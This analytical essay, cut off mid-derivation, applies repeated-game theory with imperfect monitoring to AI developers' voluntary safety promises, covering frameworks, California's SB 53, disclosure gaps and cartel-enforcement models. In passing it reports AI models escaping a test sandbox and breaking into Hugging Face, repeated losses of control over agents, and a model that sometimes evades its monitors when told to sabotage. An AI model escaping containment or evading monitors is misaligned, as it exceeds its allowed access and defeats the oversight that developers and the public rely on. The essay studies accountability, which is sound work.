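# Imperfect monitoring of AI developers' safety conduct and the limits of repeated-game enforcement

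## Safety promises as a repeated game

Imperfect monitoring is a term from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. It means that people must judge a partner's conduct from signals because they cannot observe it directly. Economists worked out much of the theory for cartels, whose members cannot sue a cheat and often cannot tell a rival's secret price cut from a slump in demand.

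The developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, are in a similar position with the public. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to safeguard them accordingly. No court enforces most of these promises, and outsiders see little of the work they cover. But developers depend on customers, staff, investors, governments and rival developers, any of whom can reward or punish them. The usual hope is that fear of losing these groups' trust keeps developers honest. The theory of repeated games gives the conditions under which that hope is reasonable.

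### What a developer promises, and who enforces it

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out the tests and safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. Most of the promises in these documents commit the developer to having certain protections in place once a model can do a certain dangerous thing.

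In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. These protections include classifiers (programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous material), access controls for users exempted from the screening, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security measures. An engineer at Anthropic could find out in an afternoon whether the classifiers are running, but a customer sees at most that the model refuses some questions.

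Anthropic describes this policy as voluntary. It wrote the policy, decides what it means, and issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause development if the required safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic said that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones. The same version introduced a public list of safety goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". Williams and Freund came to view the change fairly favourably, but they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. An outside party does check once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

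A small lapse in 2024 illustrates how much monitoring depends on self-reporting. In October of that year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of safety evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its own policy. It judged the risk minimal, which seems right, and lengthened the interval to six months. Outsiders probably would not have noticed the delay if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

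Law covers some of AI developers' safety conduct. California has an AI safety statute, SB 53. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for it and says its scaling policy "remains our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August 2026, after its own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

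Governments can also sue once something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. The suit relies on general statutes about unfair competition and public nuisance. It came four months after the attack, which was an unusually visible failure because it made the news. When a developer skips a test or quietly weakens a safeguard and nobody has yet been harmed, enforcement depends mostly on the audience's trust.

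### One round

A one-shot game is a situation in which each player chooses once, collects a payoff, and never meets the others again. Suppose that a developer has made a safety promise. The audience either trusts it (buys its products, works for it, leaves it unregulated) or withholds trust, and the developer either keeps the promise or breaks it. The developer's payoffs are these:

| | Developer keeps its promise | Developer breaks its promise |
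|---|---|---|
| Audience trusts | 1 | 1.5 |
| Audience withholds trust | 0 | 0 |

Payoffs are measured in units of what a developer earns from one period of business while trusted. The extra 0.5 is the breach gain, g, which is the money and time a developer saves by skipping a test or releasing a model early. The numbers are illustrative, not measured. Zero represents whatever a distrusted developer still earns, so it need not mean bankruptcy. The audience most prefers to trust a developer that keeps its promise, then to withhold trust, and least prefers to trust a developer that breaks its promise.

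If the game is played only once, the audience has no reason to believe the developer's promise. A trusted developer earns 1.5 by breaking the promise and 1 by keeping it, so it breaks it. The audience anticipates this and withholds trust, so the developer earns 0. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Yet both sides would prefer the outcome in which the audience trusts the developer and the developer keeps its promise.

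### Many rounds

In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation many times, so they can respond in later periods to what others did earlier. How much those later responses matter depends on the discount factor δ, the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. A developer that earns 1 in every period values the whole stream at 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ), which is 10 when δ = 0.9.

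The discount factor δ depends on the chance that the relationship will end as well as on interest rates. If in each period there is a one in ten chance that the developer fails, gets bought, or otherwise stops needing anyone's trust, then δ cannot be above 0.9, even at an interest rate of zero. This matters more for AI than for most industries because a developer may be convinced that it is about to build a system so powerful that customers and regulators will no longer have any hold over the developer. Such a developer has a low δ, whatever discount rate its accountants use.

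A known last round is worse still. If everybody knows that round 20 is the last, the developer breaks its promise in that round because nothing follows. The audience expects this and withholds trust in round 20, whatever has happened before. Keeping the promise in round 19 therefore earns the developer no trust in round 20, so it breaks its promise in round 19 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An unknown end date lowers δ but does not cause this unravelling.

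The simplest way to use the future as a threat is a trigger strategy: cooperate until there is a breach, then punish. In its harshest form the audience trusts the developer until the first broken promise and never again. Under perfect monitoring, where everyone sees every past action, the developer can compare two plans. If it keeps its promise for good, it earns 1/(1−δ). If it breaks the promise now, it earns 1 + g once and 0 from then on. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

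1/(1−δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(1+g).

With g = 0.5 the threshold is 1/3, so a developer that values next period's earnings at only a third of today's would still find it worthwhile to keep its promise. Breaching later does not help either, because the developer faces the same comparison in every period in which the audience still trusts it.

The punishment can also be temporary. If trust returns after T periods, a breach costs the developer δ + δ² + … + δᵀ in lost business, and the promise holds when that sum is at least g. The table applies both conditions to several breach gains, using illustrative numbers.

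| Breach gain g | Lowest δ at which the promise holds (punishment without end) | Periods of lost trust needed when δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.90 | no finite number is enough |

If outsiders could see everything, a mild threat would be enough to keep a fairly patient developer from giving in to small temptations. But even perfect observation would be barely enough to deter the breach at the bottom of the table, which is worth nine periods of trusted business. A breach could conceivably be worth that much if it gave the developer a decisive lead over every competitor.

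In the model, the audience would carry out its threat to withhold trust. Once everyone expects a developer that has lost trust to keep breaking its promises, withholding trust is the audience's best reply, and a developer that nobody will trust has no reason to behave better. Real customers may not follow through, because a firm that has built its software around one developer's model loses a good deal by leaving, and after an apology both sides might prefer to start afresh. If the developer expects this, the threat deters it less. Short punishments are more credible because the audience loses less by carrying them out, and the table suggests that they are long enough to deter a breach when the gain from it is small.

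The general result behind such calculations is the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium for any outcome that they could produce by some pattern of choices and that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. With three or more players, some versions also need a technical condition on the payoffs. In the running model, the audience can hold a developer to 0 by withholding trust, and a developer that keeps its promise earns 1, so with enough patience there is an equilibrium in which it keeps its promise.

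Many less attractive outcomes are also possible. Permanent distrust is always an equilibrium. If both sides are patient enough, it is also an equilibrium for the developer to break its promise every tenth period and for the audience to tolerate this, as long as the audience gains more from the nine good periods than it loses in the tenth. The theorem shows which outcomes are possible but does not predict which one a real industry will settle into. That probably depends on what the audience has come to expect and what it agrees to call a breach.

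### Customers, governments and rivals

Customers, employees and governments enforce a developer's promise by giving or withdrawing something the developer wants. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gives a first-hand account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit has joined because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The account is plausible, but Amodei has an interest in it because Anthropic recruits on its reputation for safety. It also covers only practices that job candidates had heard of. Checking other practices takes effort, which *Trust or Check* (2026) models as a fee the user pays for each check in a repeated game between users and developers.

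Rival developers can also police each other. Suppose two of them each earn 1 per period when both take costly precautions and 0 when neither does. A developer that drops its precautions while the other keeps them earns 1.5, and the other earns less than 0. Each follows the rule "I take precautions as long as you do". Breaking the rule brings 1.5 once and 0 afterwards, whereas keeping it brings 1 in every period. Keeping it is therefore worthwhile if the discount factor δ is at least g/(1+g) = 1/3, where g = 0.5 is the one-time gain from breaking it. This is the same threshold as when customers do the policing.

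Something close to this rule already exists in writing. Anthropic has a set of commitments that apply only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting the same standard. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, had already argued that developers are more likely to take precautions if they trust that their competitors will. The conditions it lists as helpful include a low advantage from defecting, which is a small g, and a large shared benefit from safe development, which widens the distance between 1 and 0. Another is low exposure, meaning that a careful company does not lose much when another is careless. Exposure is not in the formula, which compares only what the defector gets, but it matters to a developer that doubts whether its rival will cooperate in the first place.

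The two kinds of policing differ in whom the punishment harms. When customers leave a careless developer, the harm falls mostly on that developer and the customers themselves. When a rival retaliates by dropping its own precautions, it puts the public at greater risk, even though the public broke no promise.

### Seeing a breach

The analysis so far assumes that any breach is clearly visible. Game theorists distinguish two ways this assumption can fail, depending on who sees what.

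Under public monitoring, nobody in the audience observes the developer's conduct, but everyone sees the same signal of it, such as news of a security incident or a published safety report. The signal may be noisy, meaning it sometimes looks bad after good conduct or good after bad conduct. But everyone knows that everyone else has seen it, so the whole audience can react at once.

Under private monitoring, each player sees signals that the others do not. An employee may know that a team skipped a test, a government laboratory may have its own results on a model, and an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with access close to an employee's) may have read internal records that customers will never see. Any of them might want to react, but none can be sure what the others know or whether they will react too. A customer who leaves alone hardly hurts a large developer.

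Two probabilities describe how good a signal is. The false-alarm rate, p, is the chance of a bad signal in a period when the developer kept its promise. The detection rate, q, is the chance of a bad signal in a period when it broke the promise. Perfect monitoring means p = 0 and q = 1. The likelihood ratio, LR = q/p, measures how much more likely a bad signal is after a breach than after compliance. When LR = 1, the signal carries no information about whether the developer kept its promise.

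Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer has a publicly reported security incident in one period out of twenty, and a careless one in one out of four. Then p = 0.05, q = 0.25 and LR = 5. An audience that had put the chance of a breach at 10 per cent starts from odds of 1 to 9. An incident raises those odds to 5 to 9, or a probability of about 36 per cent, so the developer has still more likely than not kept its promise. A period without an incident leads to a smaller change, lowering the estimate from 10 per cent to about 8.

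In most earlier formal models of AI races, developers choose their level of safety once. *Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, varies what teams know about capabilities but leaves out whether anyone can observe their precautions. Some models run over many rounds, but *To regulate or not* (2019) gives unsafe developers a fixed chance of being found out, and *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a partner can easily identify a violator. Newer work allows observation to fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, rivals hide their internal capabilities for a time.

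The sustained value, v, is the best average payoff per period that a developer can earn in an equilibrium in which it keeps its promise. Under perfect monitoring v is 1, the full value of being trusted, because the audience never has to carry out its threat of punishment. When honest developers sometimes produce bad signals, an audience that reacts to those signals will sometimes punish a developer that did nothing wrong, but letting them pass makes breaches more profitable. The question is how much of the full value a developer can still earn when outsiders cannot tell a breach from bad luck.

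## Which breaches outsiders can see

The share of the full value that a developer can keep depends on the false-alarm rate p and the detection rate q, which vary from promise to promise. Anyone can check on launch day whether a developer has published a report on its new model, but almost nobody outside the company can check whether it has encrypted the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The two promises may matter equally, but outsiders are much more likely to notice a breach of the first.

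Developers' promises fall roughly into four classes, based on when and to whom a breach would be clear. Some breaches are visible at once, some come to light late or only after harm, some are visible only to insiders, and some remain open to dispute even when everyone has all the facts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, contains promises of all four kinds.

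### Visible at once

A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what it found, released alongside the model. OpenAI promises in its framework to give details of its risk assessments at every launch, "in system cards or in other reporting". It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. If it had published no card, journalists and rival developers would probably have noticed within hours.

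According to the National Law Review, California law now requires every developer of frontier models to publish a transparency report at or before the release of a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the model's release date, its intended uses, the kinds of output it produces and a way to contact the developer. A missing report could, in rare cases, be a false alarm, for example when the developer considers a release too minor to need one. A thin report is harder to catch than a missing one, because a developer can supply all of these details without telling readers anything about the model's dangers.

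### Visible late, or only after harm

OpenAI writes in the same framework, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, and egress is the traffic that leaves it. Outsiders can't tell a strong sandbox from a weak one until something gets out.

In July 2026 something did. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that linked their sandbox to the internet, and went on to break into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. The victim saw the failure before the developer did. (Whether such an escape means that a developer was careless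 or unlucky is a separate problem, and a hard one.)

Outsiders might have heard nothing if there had been no victim. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but KQED notes that the requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. In July, KQED could describe two escapes at OpenAI. The California Attorney General states in a November complaint that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The difference suggests that most escapes stay out of public sight, but the two counts do not give a detection rate, because they cover different periods and some of the 80 may have been trivial.

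### Visible only to insiders

OpenAI promises that model weights are "protected through encryption (at rest and in transit)". If it stopped encrypting them, customers would notice no difference. They would learn of it through a theft, a leak or a whistleblower, if at all.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing breaches in internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company before or without public release. OpenAI's framework covers externally deployed models "and in some cases" internal ones. The company went further for Astra. The system card describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff may use it, an initial period of restricted use, and monitoring of everything the model does with tools. OpenAI also reports there that it paused internal workloads that did not comply with these safeguards until they did. The public knows that some internal work fell short of the new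 rules only because OpenAI disclosed it, and a less candid developer could have left this out at almost no risk.

Outsiders also cannot assess evaluations that a developer runs but does not report. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks whether AI companies follow their own safety policies, asked Google whether it had published any. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account for the project, reports that Google first said its evaluations of the earlier model applied, and then said it had run additional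 ones, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. This may be true, but a reader who cannot see the additional evaluations cannot tell whether the results were good or whether Google ran the tests at all.

Pledged shares of computing power also belong in this class. In the best-known example, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to Superalignment, a new team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. Companies generally keep private how they divide their chips among teams. The first public evidence came from Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page from October 2026, lists it first among four safety teams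 that the company has dissolved in roughly two years.

The pledge's wording would have made compliance hard to judge even for someone with access to OpenAI's accounts. OpenAI set no yearly schedule, so it could have left most of the promised computing to the fourth year without breaking its word. It also defined the share as a fifth of its 2023 stock of computing power, which would be only 2 per cent of the total if that stock grew tenfold.

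### Arguable with all the facts

A promise to add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability depends on somebody deciding that the model has crossed it. OpenAI writes in its framework that this decision reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is a sensible way to read messy test results, since OpenAI notes that some tests can rule out a dangerous ability but passing them does not establish it. However, two honest experts with the same files can reach different judgements, and the person whose judgement decides the matter works for the developer.

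OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which it keeps alongside the new one, has produced two such disputes. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). OpenAI answered that the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that the model had not shown this ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Gallagher adds that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear, and that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Even under OpenAI's reading, then, nobody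 could reliably check whether the safeguards were required.

The other dispute followed the Hugging Face attack. Outside experts thought that a model OpenAI was using internally had reached Critical, the top cyber rating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that "a plain reading" of the framework supported this view. Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether the model had reached Critical, but the company did not answer. In September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and said it was the company's first model to reach that level.

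Even when a safety commitment sets a numerical threshold, people can disagree about which models it covers. Elon Musk's company xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. Nobody disputed the score, but the company said the threshold did not apply to a model meant for coding.

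### Rough values

The table gives p and q for each class. These values are judgements, and other people would choose somewhat different ones. The row for late breaches reuses the running example's illustrative numbers for security incidents. The last two columns show what an audience should believe if it initially put the chance of a breach at 10 per cent.

| How a breach shows itself | Bad signal | p | q | LR | Chance of a breach after a bad signal | Chance of a breach after no bad signal |
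|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | No report on launch day | 0.02 | 0.90 | 45 | 83% | 1% |
| Late, or after harm | Publicly reported incident | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 36% | 8% |
| To insiders only | Leak or whistleblower's complaint | 0.02 | 0.06 | 3 | 25% | 10% |
| Arguable | Public accusation by an outside expert | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 16% | 7% |

Outsiders won't always notice when a developer fails to publish a full report, because a thin one can pass for it. Breaches that only insiders can see may be reported when none occurred, because employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge. False alarms are most common for promises that are open to interpretation, since watchdogs will contest close calls even when the developer has judged them correctly.

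The last column matters as much as the one before it. When a launch-day report appears, the audience can almost rule out that the developer skipped it. But the audience learns very little if no employee complains about weight security, since its estimate of the chance of a breach only falls from 10 per cent to 9.6. Years of silence about weight security may feel like a good record, but they are weak evidence that a developer is keeping its promise.

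### The missing risk tiers

A dispute from September 2026 suggests that it can be difficult to establish even that part of a published report is missing, although that ought to be the easiest breach to show.

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models (California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12). The developer chooses the rules it must then follow.

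For this purpose, OpenAI uses the framework it published in May, which covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It sets out tiers from 1 to 3 for three of these. For instance, a model at Tier 2 for loss of control can do the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade monitoring.

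Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project found none of these tiers in the system cards that followed, which covered the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. The project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The law allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

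OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the new framework explained how its practices lined up with particular legal requirements. OpenAI had described the two documents similarly when it published the new one in May. It did not directly address the missing tiers in either statement.

Outsiders could see the omission without inside information, but there are good arguments on both sides about whether it was a breach. The Midas Project can point out that OpenAI created the tiers, says it reviews them for each category when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, and promises to publish details of its assessments at launch. A reader would expect those details to include the result. The project also says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control,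 the danger that the July escapes had just illustrated, so the ratings OpenAI does publish cannot replace the missing one.

OpenAI's wording leaves it several ways to avoid publishing a tier. It says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It promises details of its assessments but does not explicitly promise to publish the tier itself. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation. Its loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory" except for the risks of AI self-improvement, which the Preparedness Framework does rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High in that category.

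For cyber offence, the complaint seems to be mostly about labels, because the definition of Tier 3 is close to that of Critical and OpenAI published Astra's Critical rating prominently. The gap for loss of control is more serious. The Astra card contains much of the evidence a reader would need, including OpenAI's report that the model can sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage. Tier 2 requires that a model evade detection "reliably". A published tier would have shown whether OpenAI judged that "sometimes" under instruction meets that standard. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned a tier without publishing it or never assigned one. If it never assigned one, it skipped part of its own assessment, which only its staff could confirm.

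The Astra card still lacked the tiers some weeks after the complaint. By 29 September OpenAI had made six entries in the card's change log, and none of them added tiers. California's November suit over the Hugging Face attack rests on general statutes, so it will probably not settle whether omitting a tier violates SB 53.

In the terms of the model, the audience saw this signal perfectly and still could not be sure of a breach. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the framework obliged OpenAI to publish its tiers. After seeing the omission, the customer should also put the chance of a breach at 50 per cent. Looking harder at the system card will not raise that figure, because the remaining doubt is all about what OpenAI promised. That doubt also differs from person to person. A watchdog that is 90 per cent sure that the framework required publication and a customer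 who is 30 per cent sure have seen the same page, but only the watchdog has reason to act. People who agree on the facts may therefore not respond together, and a common response is what makes lost trust damaging to a developer.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to check developers' promises from outside. It assesses eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and that Apple joined in 2024. These ranged from red-teaming (deliberately attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) to marking AI-generated images, and had no penalties or procedure for checking compliance.

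Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the text, and scored all 16 companies on each one. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024 and left out leaks and press reports. A company received a 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The averages by type of promise vary even more:

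| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The watermarking score overstates performance because half the companies make no audio or image models and so met the commitment by default; the other eight averaged 84 per cent. The abstract gives 17 per cent for weight security, which differs from the figure here because Palantir has full marks in the detailed scores but is listed in the text among 11 companies with none.

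The study cannot establish whether companies keep the promises people can check and neglect the rest, though the ranking fits that explanation. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and they note that a company may have kept its promise without publishing anything. For some promises, it is even prudent to publish nothing, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help someone steal them.

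Suppose the bad signal is "no public evidence". A company that keeps a promise to report publicly will nearly always leave evidence. If the search misses that evidence one time in twenty, p is 0.05, q is close to 1, and the likelihood ratio (LR) is about 20. For weight security, suppose that a company with good protections describes them publicly only a third of the time. Then p is 0.67, q is again close to 1, and LR is only 1.5. An audience that initially put the chance of a breach at 10 per cent would raise it to about 69 per cent after a zero on reporting, but only to about 14 per cent after a zero on weight security. (These inputs are illustrative too.) The low average for weight security is therefore good evidence that outsiders cannot see companies' protections, but weak evidence that those protections are poor.

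Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76 per cent. They attribute the disagreements mainly to vague wording, such as promises to protect children or advance privacy, and to the uneven detail of the companies' documents. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Since careful readers of the same documents disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, it must be arguable whether companies kept a fair number of their promises.

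### What has changed since 2024

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that make them, and let the public verify them. SB 53 partly meets the last recommendation by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. A missing framework is now a breach of law as well as a zero on a scorecard. Developers still decide how precise their promises are, and they have an interest in leaving themselves room. The phrase "where appropriate and practicable", for example, gives OpenAI a lot of discretion.

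Developers also publish more about their internal practices. In the 2025 study, OpenAI earned no point for a programme to detect insider threats. It now says in its framework that it screens and trains staff and monitors for anomalous activity, which would probably earn the point today. A few published sentences would then have raised its score, but outsiders would be no better able to tell whether the monitoring works. OpenAI also cites external security audits and certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. These do check the company's general security practice, but not its particular promises about AI.

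The fines are too small to have much effect on the incentive to breach. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion. If one unit in the running example stands for that revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.00005 of a unit, and even a fine that was sure to be imposed would lower the breach gain g only from 0.5 to 0.49995. Measured against a profit of $1 billion, the fine would still be only a thousandth. An official finding could matter much more than the money. If a court ruled that a developer had failed to publish its tiers as required, the watchdog and the doubtful customer would share one reading of the promise, and each would know that the other had seen the ruling.

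## Punishment when the public signal is noisy

Even if everyone agrees on what a developer has promised and follows the same news about whether it is keeping its word, the news will sometimes be bad when the developer has done nothing wrong. The audience must therefore decide whether to react to bad news. Economists studying how cartels hold together faced the same problem, and we can use their tools to calculate how much an honest developer can still earn.

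### Price wars that nobody caused

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models an industry in which firms selling the same product have agreed to limit output to keep the price high. Any firm could make more money by secretly producing extra. The other firms cannot see its output, only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces but also when demand happens to drop.

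The firms therefore agree on a trigger price and keep restricting output while the market price stays above it. When the price drops below it, every firm returns to the output it would choose in ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods. Then they resume the agreement.

A firm tempted to cheat weighs the extra profit it would make today against the extra risk of setting off a price war. The agreement holds when the two balance. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, points out that a lower trigger price brings fewer wars but makes cheating more tempting, and that longer wars discourage cheating but waste more profit.

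If the firms have chosen the trigger price and the length of the price war well, no firm ever cheats. Each can work out that the others gain nothing by cheating, so it knows that a low price means demand was weak, but the price war starts anyway.

In Green and Porter's model, firms fight price wars even though they all know that nobody cheated. Joining in is each firm's best reply, because a firm that restricted its output while the others competed would lose profit. If firms ignored low prices, cheating would be profitable and nobody would restrict output when prices are high either.

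Green and Porter's numerical example is a hypothetical industry whose trade association publishes prices every week. In a normal week, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger, which starts a ten-week price war. The industry therefore has about one war a year and spends a fifth of its time at war, even though no firm cheats. The numbers resemble estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s. Price wars help hold the cartel together in this model, although economists had often taken sudden ones as a sign that a cartel was falling apart.

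### From cartels to safety promises

Each element of the cartel story has a counterpart among AI developers.

| Cartel | Safety promises |
|---|---|
| Restricted output | A kept promise, with the tests and safeguards it requires |
| Secret extra output | A hidden breach, such as a skipped test, which brings the gain g |
| Market price | Public news about the developer, such as security incidents |
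| Weak demand | Bad luck that a careful developer can also have |
| Trigger price | How bad the news must be before the audience reacts |
| Price war | Customers leave, recruits turn down jobs, governments impose restrictions |
| Length of the war | How long the audience waits before it trusts the developer again |

The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 could have happened even if the developer was careful, or it could have happened because the developer put too few barriers in the way. An investigation can sometimes distinguish these cases, which raises the likelihood ratio LR. An audience that reacts only to the headline can't tell them apart, just as a cartel member who sees a low price can't tell whether a rival cheated or demand fell.

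Cartel members watch the price and might also cheat, whereas a developer's audience only watches, since it has made no safety promise. Like cartel members in a price war, the audience suffers from its own punishment, because it gives up a product that it wanted and that was probably safe.

Green and Porter admit that their assumptions are restrictive, and AI development fits some better than others. They assume an industry stable enough for everybody to know what to expect, whereas Anthropic keeps rewriting its scaling policy. They also assume that firms cannot single out one suspect for punishment, which is often false for AI developers and greatly affects the size of the loss.

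In Green and Porter's equilibrium, the audience's suspicion that the developer broke its promise starts at zero and stays there, even after an incident. The audience still withdraws trust, but only because the developer would have broken its promise if it had expected no reaction. Real audiences do have suspicions, and an incident adds to them, as in the earlier example where 10 per cent became 36. How these suspicions build up over time is a matter of reputation.

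### Promised values

Green and Porter studied one kind of rule, a trigger followed by a price war of fixed length. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) gives a way to find the best rule of any kind without comparing every possible plan for responding to what happened in each past period. It describes an equilibrium by what the players do now and what each can expect to earn from next period onwards after each possible signal. Economists call these expected earnings continuation values or promised values.

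Such a plan must meet two conditions. Today's payoff and the promised values must add up to the plan's intended value, and no player may gain by acting differently today, given how that would change the odds of each signal. Promised values act like bonuses and fines in an employment contract, but no court enforces them, so each must be something the players could earn in an equilibrium starting next period.

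This defines equilibrium values in terms of other equilibrium values. Abreu and his co-authors resolved the circularity with a property they call self-generation. A set of values is self-generating if players can produce each value in it with some action today and promises of future values drawn only from the same set. Every value in such a set is an equilibrium value, because once players take the action that goes with it, the signal determines which promised value comes next. That value is also in the set, so it has its own action and promised values, and the process can continue forever.

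The running example with perfect monitoring is a simple case. It is convenient to measure values as averages per period, with weight 1−δ on today's payoff and weight δ on the average from tomorrow onwards. The set containing just 0 and 1 is self-generating if the developer is patient enough:

- The players produce 0 when the audience withholds trust today and will do so forever, whatever happens.
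- They produce 1 when the audience trusts, the developer keeps its promise, and the promised value is 1 after compliance and 0 after a breach. A breach would be worth (1−δ)(1+g), and this is no more than 1 when δ ≥ g/(1+g).

That is the threshold of one third that came out of comparing the two income streams directly.

The example used only the best and worst values of the developer's future, and these are enough in general. Suppose the audience wants to punish a bad signal mildly, by giving the developer a future worth half of its best value. It could instead toss a public coin, continuing to trust the developer on heads and abandoning it for good on tails. The developer's expected value is the same, so its incentives are too. A lottery between the two extremes can replace any value in between. Real audiences don't use such lotteries, but withdrawing trust for a limited time has the same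 effect on the developer.

### The formula for the sustained value

With a noisy signal, the audience starts by trusting the developer and keeps trusting it after every good signal. After a bad signal, it permanently withdraws trust with probability r and otherwise keeps trusting the developer. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, works out this rule for two partners who share one signal, and the algebra is the same for one developer and its audience.

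If the developer keeps its promise, it earns 1 today. Trust ends only if the signal is bad (probability p) and the audience then leaves (probability r). So its average value is

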